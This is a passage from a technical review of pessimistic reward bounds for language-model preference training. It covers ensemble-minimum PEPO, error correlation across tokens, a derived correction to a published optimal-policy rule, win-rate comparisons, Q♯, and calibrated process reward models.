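where the sum runs over all tokens b. Suppose one member gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The minima are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The first token was one member's clear favourite but loses to the second, which both members find fairly likely. The sum covers one vocabulary instead of every possible response, so it is easy to compute, and the sampler never has to reject a draft.

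The matching estimate of a response's reward adds up the lowest log-ratio at each position. Let d(ℓ, t) be the log-ratio that member ℓ gives the token at position t. For every member k,

Σ [ min over ℓ of d(ℓ, t) ] ≤ Σ d(k, t)

because no minimum exceeds member k's own log-ratio. This includes the member with the lowest total, so the sum of the minima never exceeds the minimum of the sums.

Barla and colleagues conclude that the token-level estimate is at least as pessimistic as the whole-response one. They leave out PEPO's centring here, but the lower bound on the gap between two responses still holds without it. This is because the first response's lowest total minus the second's highest is at most any single member's gap, whatever zero point each member uses.

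The argument applies only to totals, so the estimate for a single token can still be too high. For example, if the true log-ratios of two tokens are 0.1 and 0.5 and the estimates are 0.3 and 0, the estimated total of 0.3 is below the true total of 0.6, but the estimate for the first token is three times the true value.

### Members that divide the credit differently

Suppose the ensemble consists of the two policies from the earlier example, which both fitted an 80 per cent preference for aa over bb but credited different tokens. At β = 1, the first policy has token log-ratios of 0.470 and 0 for aa, and −0.916 and 0 for bb. The second has 0 and 0.470 for aa, and 0 and −0.916 for bb.

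The gap between aa and bb is 1.386 in both members. The token-level lower bound on the gap takes the lowest log-ratio for aa and the highest for bb at each position. All four values are 0, so the bound is 0. This bound is valid, but it loses the 1.386 gap, which is the only thing the data established.

The policy itself uses the minimum for both responses. The estimated reward is 0 for aa and −1.832 for bb, because bb loses 0.916 at each position. The token-level rule writes aa 6.25 times as often as bb, while either member alone writes it 4 times as often. The minimum is meant to make the policy cautious, but here it makes the policy more confident than any of its members. Each estimate is a valid lower bound on its response's total, but the difference between two lower bounds need not be a lower bound on the difference between the totals. Taking the minimum over whole responses keeps the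 ratio at 4.

### How the margins add up

Suppose a response has 400 tokens and the error in each log-ratio is independent, with standard deviation 0.02. The errors partly cancel when summed, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √400 = 0.4. A lower bound set two standard deviations below the estimated total subtracts 0.8 from it. Setting a two-standard-deviation lower bound for each token and adding up the bounds subtracts 400 × 0.04 = 16 from the same total.

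The same thing happens with minima. The lowest of three normally distributed estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations below their mean. With three members, the minimum of the totals is about 0.34 too low, and the sum of the minima is about 6.8 too low. The error in the sum is also proportional to length, so an optimiser that compared such sums would favour short responses regardless of their quality.

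If each token's error has standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the sum of the errors over n tokens has variance nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between any two errors | Standard deviation of the total | Two-deviation margin for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.83 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 16 |

Adding up the separate margins gives the right margin for the total only when the errors are perfectly correlated, and otherwise gives one that is too large. But assuming the errors are independent can give a margin that is far too small, since a correlation of 0.01 more than doubles the margin the total needs.

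Zhao and colleagues report that the correlation between the noise at neighbouring positions was below 0.05 at every stage of training, and they treat the noise as nearly independent. That is good enough for weighting tokens in a loss, which was their purpose. For a bound, however, even a correlation of 0.05 matters if it persists over hundreds of positions. Autocorrelation also normally measures departures from the mean, so it would miss an error that raises the estimate for every token of a response by the same small amount. And checkpoints from one run can't reveal errors caused by the training comparisons they share.

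Errors can also be negatively correlated across tokens. In the example with aa and bb, the two members disagree by 0.470 about each token of aa but agree on the total. Comparisons of whole responses tend to produce this pattern, because they constrain the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. Adding up margins that are wide enough for each token then gives a far too wide margin for the total, while a margin calculated from the total is far too narrow for a single token.

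### Disagreement that comes later

Barla and colleagues state in the May 2026 version of their paper that the renormalised rule is the optimal policy for the token-level reward under the KL penalty. A small example contradicts this. The example and the correction that follows are calculated from their formulas and are not published findings.

Two members both assign probability 1/2 to each of a and b as the first token. If the first token is a, the first member assigns probability 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b for the next token, while the second assigns 0.1 to a and 0.9 to b. If the first token is b, both members assign probability 1/2 to each.

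| Response | First member | Second member | Lower of the two | Lower of the two, rescaled | Step-by-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.25 |

Under the whole-response minimum, the first token is *a* with probability 1/6. Under the step-by-step rule, the probability is 1/2, because the members agree about the first token. After *a*, the minima are 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 1/2 and 1/2, so the result does not reflect the members' disagreement.

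In this example, the sum of the minima equals the minimum of the sums for every response. Both versions of PEPO therefore maximise the same reward and should have the same optimal policy. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, that reward is log(0.05/0.25) = −1.61 for aa and ab, and 0 for ba and bb. After the KL penalty, the expected reward is −0.51 for the policy whose first token is a with probability 1/6, and −0.80 for the step-by-step rule.

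To find what the rule lacks, treat the lowest log-ratio as the reward for a token:

r(s, a) = β · min over ℓ of log( π_ℓ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

Putting this reward into the soft Bellman equation cancels the reference model and gives

V(s) = β log Σ [ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(a|s) ] exp( V(s′)/β )

where s′ is the state after token a. The optimal policy is then

π\*(a|s) = [ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(a|s) ] · exp( V(s′)/β ) / exp( V(s)/β )

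The published rule leaves out the factor exp(V(s′)/β). This is harmless for a single DPO policy, because its probabilities add up to one in every state, so the soft value of its own log-ratio reward is zero and the factor is 1. But the minima add up to less than one wherever members disagree, which makes V negative in that state and in the states that lead to it. In the example, the factor is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 after a and 1 after b. Including it gives the first tokens weights of 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 1, so a has the correct probability of 1/6.

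The formula Cohen and colleagues derive for ordinary rewards has a matching factor for the continuations after each token. The step-by-step rule is exact only if exp(V(s′)/β) is the same for every next token, as it is at the last position of a response.

The omission also affects the theory. Barla and colleagues bound the token-level policy's shortfall by √(C(π\*) · E²), where E² is the mean squared error of the token-level reward estimate on the data. Their proof relies on the policy being optimal for that estimate, but in the example the policy falls 0.29 short of that optimum. They also don't show how quickly E² shrinks as data accumulate, and the margins calculated above suggest it may be large for long responses.

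Adding the factor back would take a lot of computation. It equals the probability that a sampler would keep every token of a continuation written by member k if it kept each token with probability min π_ℓ / π_k. Estimating that probability requires sampling continuations, which the token-level version was designed to avoid.

The corrected rule would also bias the optimal policy towards short responses. If the minima add up to 0.99 in every state, the factor is 0.13 with 200 tokens left and 0.018 with 400, which strongly favours finishing early. Renormalising at each step removes this bias by ignoring all later disagreement, including the part that should matter.

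### Win rates against other methods

Barla and colleagues tested token-level PEPO on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged each answer against one from the tested model before its preference training. The table gives the percentage of wins, with standard errors across prompts.

| Model | Token-level PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
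| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

The leads over χPO are 5.4 and 4.4 points, or about 2.5 standard errors each, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain them. But the standard errors leave out differences between training runs, and every experiment used the same seed. Each method's score also comes from the epoch that did best on this same test, which raises all the scores somewhat.

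PEPO's rivals were at some disadvantage. Several other models, including GPT-4, wrote the training responses, so χPO lost its guarantee. Barla and colleagues present this as the situation PEPO was built for, which is fair because it is common. The supervised loss covered both rejected and preferred responses, although the original method used only the preferred ones.

With the token-level version, generating and judging the answers took about 1.25 hours on one A100, roughly a third of the time needed for relaxed rejection sampling. After one epoch on the Llama model, relaxed rejection sampling had the higher win rate. This would be expected if ignoring later disagreement lowers quality somewhat, but the two methods also choose tokens differently. The token-level version used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest minimum, so renormalisation had no effect on the reported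 results.

Combining several models can improve answers even without pessimism. Repeating the same test with the models' average probability instead of the minimum would show how much of the gain comes from pessimism.

Win rates cannot be used to check whether a lower bound holds. Subtracting 100 from the estimated reward of every response would make nearly any lower bound true, and adding 100 would make it false, but the output would be the same in both cases.

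### Distributions of outcomes

Ensembles measure uncertainty by how much their members disagree, while some other estimators predict a distribution directly. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to predict the distribution of final rewards if the reference model continues from a given state and token. The exponential-average formula then turns this distribution into a soft Q-value. Reweighting the reference model's token probabilities by these values gives the optimal policy without changing the model's weights. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter value model guided a 70-billion-parameter language model. The predicted distribution doesn't depend on β, so a developer can change β without retraining.

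To collect data, the guided policy writes the first part of a response and the reference model completes it. Each finished response supplies an observed reward for the states along the completed part. Training repeats this with the improved policy so the estimates cover the states the policy visits. The model predicts a single number, the chance of success, for right-or-wrong rewards and can predict a histogram for other rewards.

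Because the model learns from finished responses, information about later success reaches the early tokens. Zhou and colleagues show this with graphs in which d separate paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the path to a given goal. After ordinary pretraining, the model picked the first step at random and then followed that path, which succeeds one time in d. Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy, while REINFORCE and RPO, which train the policy's own weights, stayed at 1/d or below.

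The predicted distribution describes how much the outcomes vary, which is different from how uncertain the estimate is. If a token leads to success exactly half the time, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 even after a million observations have narrowed the success rate to within about 0.001. If a token has been followed by only two continuations and both succeeded, a model fitted to those data alone would predict certain success, even though a success rate of 0.22 would produce the same result about 5 per cent of the time.

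Using a low quantile of the outcomes as the bound would be a mistake, because a pessimistic bound has to reflect limited knowledge rather than randomness in the outcomes. If a token has an 80 per cent chance of success, the 10 per cent quantile of the reward is 0, however precisely that chance has been measured.

### Calibrated scores for steps

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) come closer to a bound on the value itself in *Know What You Don't Know*. They found that the scores from existing process reward models, read as chances of success, are often much too high. To correct this, they had a language model write eight solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, then sampled eight continuations from every prefix that ended at a step. The target for each prefix was the share of its continuations that were correct.

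They then trained the scorer to predict the 10, 50 and 90 per cent quantiles of the target. For the 10 per cent quantile, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an equally large underestimate. If training succeeds, the true share lies below the prediction for only a tenth of prefixes. They used this low estimate to decide how many solutions to sample. A 99 per cent chance of at least one correct solution requires 7 attempts if each has a 0.5 chance of success, and 44 if each has a 0.1 chance, so an overestimate leads to too few attempts.

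A quantile prediction alone has no guarantee, but Park and colleagues describe a conformal correction that provides one. The correction is based on how far predictions exceed the measured shares on held-out prefixes. If the excess is above 0.05 for one prefix in ten, subtracting 0.05 from new predictions keeps them from exceeding the measured share about nine times in ten, with a small allowance for the number of held-out prefixes. This guarantee requires the new prefix to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. For the uncorrected predictor, they prove only that the failure rate is at least as large as the nominal one.

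Quantile regression learns each quantile separately, so the predicted 60 per cent quantile can be lower than the 50 per cent one, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this by using conditional optimal transport to learn a map from the raw scores to the measured success rates. The map is the slope of a convex function, so it never decreases and the quantiles stay in order. One trained model can also supply any quantile, such as the 3 per cent one, without retraining.

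The table compares the two papers' calibration errors when the same process reward model scores solutions by one reasoning model, R1-Qwen-7B. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and measured success across groups of predictions of similar size. MATH500 resembles the training problems, while AIME is harder.

| Source and method | MATH500 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, before calibration | 0.110 | 0.508 |
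| Park and colleagues, quantile regression | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| Ma and colleagues, before calibration | 0.188 | 0.770 |
| Ma and colleagues, quantile regression | 0.092 | 0.433 |
| Ma and colleagues, optimal transport | 0.031 | 0.423 |

Optimal transport looks better in the second paper, but its AIME predictions are still off by an average of 42 percentage points. The two papers report different errors even for the uncalibrated scores, so they must have measured the error differently. Ma and colleagues also used a simpler form of quantile regression, a single linear layer, whereas Park and colleagues adjusted weights inside the scorer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that optimal transport beats the original method. The second paper's MATH500 results include problems used in training, which makes both of its calibrated methods look better than they are.

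Quantiles can be in the right order and still all be too high. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the original scorer ranks prefixes. With another scorer, ReasonEval-7B, calibration raised the mean squared error for one model's MATH500 solutions from 0.143 to 0.216.

Pessimistic bounds also help identify noise where success is rare, which is where log-ratios at small β are most sensitive. With eight continuations, a prefix with a 1 per cent chance of success shows no successes 92 per cent of the time, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance shows none 99 per cent of the time. The two are hard to tell apart from this data, yet at β = 0.1, a token that lowers the chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent has a log-ratio of −0.23.

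### What a valid bound on one token requires

The scores above estimate the value of a state, while a log-ratio is a change in value. When the reward comes only at the end, a lower bound on a token's log-ratio requires a lower bound on the soft value after the token and an upper bound on the soft value before it. Subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a lower bound on the log-ratio, for the same reason that the minimum rule failed with aa and bb.

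In the multiplication example, the token "68" raises the reference model's chance of success from 0.66 to 0.90. Suppose a developer samples 100 continuations from each state and observes exactly these shares. The approximate 95 per cent lower limit on the chance of success after the token is 0.85, and the upper limit before it is 0.74. Both limits hold together at least 90 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the lower bound on the log-ratio is 0.1 × log(0.85/0.74) = 0.014, compared with a best estimate of 0.031. The bound is positive, which supports the conclusion that "68" helped.

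Bounding every token in a response requires a wider margin than bounding one token chosen in advance, because the margin has to grow with the number of bounds, as it does when choosing among many responses. For all the bounds to hold together with 95 per cent probability, the margin must be 3.66 standard errors for 400 tokens, and about 4.6 for a decoder that considers 50 candidates at each of 400 positions. If the decoder's earlier choices determine which states it reaches, the calibration data must cover those states too.

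| Condition | Token-level PEPO | Q♯ | Calibrated step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound concerns a defined value of a single token | No, the theory covers totals | Defined value, but no bound | No, it concerns the state after a step |
| The margin covers limited data | Partly, through disagreement between members | No | Yes on average, with the conformal correction |
| The margin covers errors that all training runs share | No | No | Yes, for problems like those used in calibration |
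| The bound holds for all tokens at once, and after selection | No | No | No |
| Later uncertainty lowers the value of earlier tokens | No | No, only later outcomes count | Yes, since each prefix has its own limit |

None of the three meets every condition. Calibrated step scores come closest. A developer could adapt them by calibrating on the reference model's continuations, using the lower quantile after a token and the upper quantile before it, and correcting both on held-out problems. This works only where a checker can mark the final answers. If only people's comparisons define the reward, someone would have to judge continuations sampled from before and after the token. Without those judgments, the bound depends on an assumed limit on the reward of responses nobody has compared.
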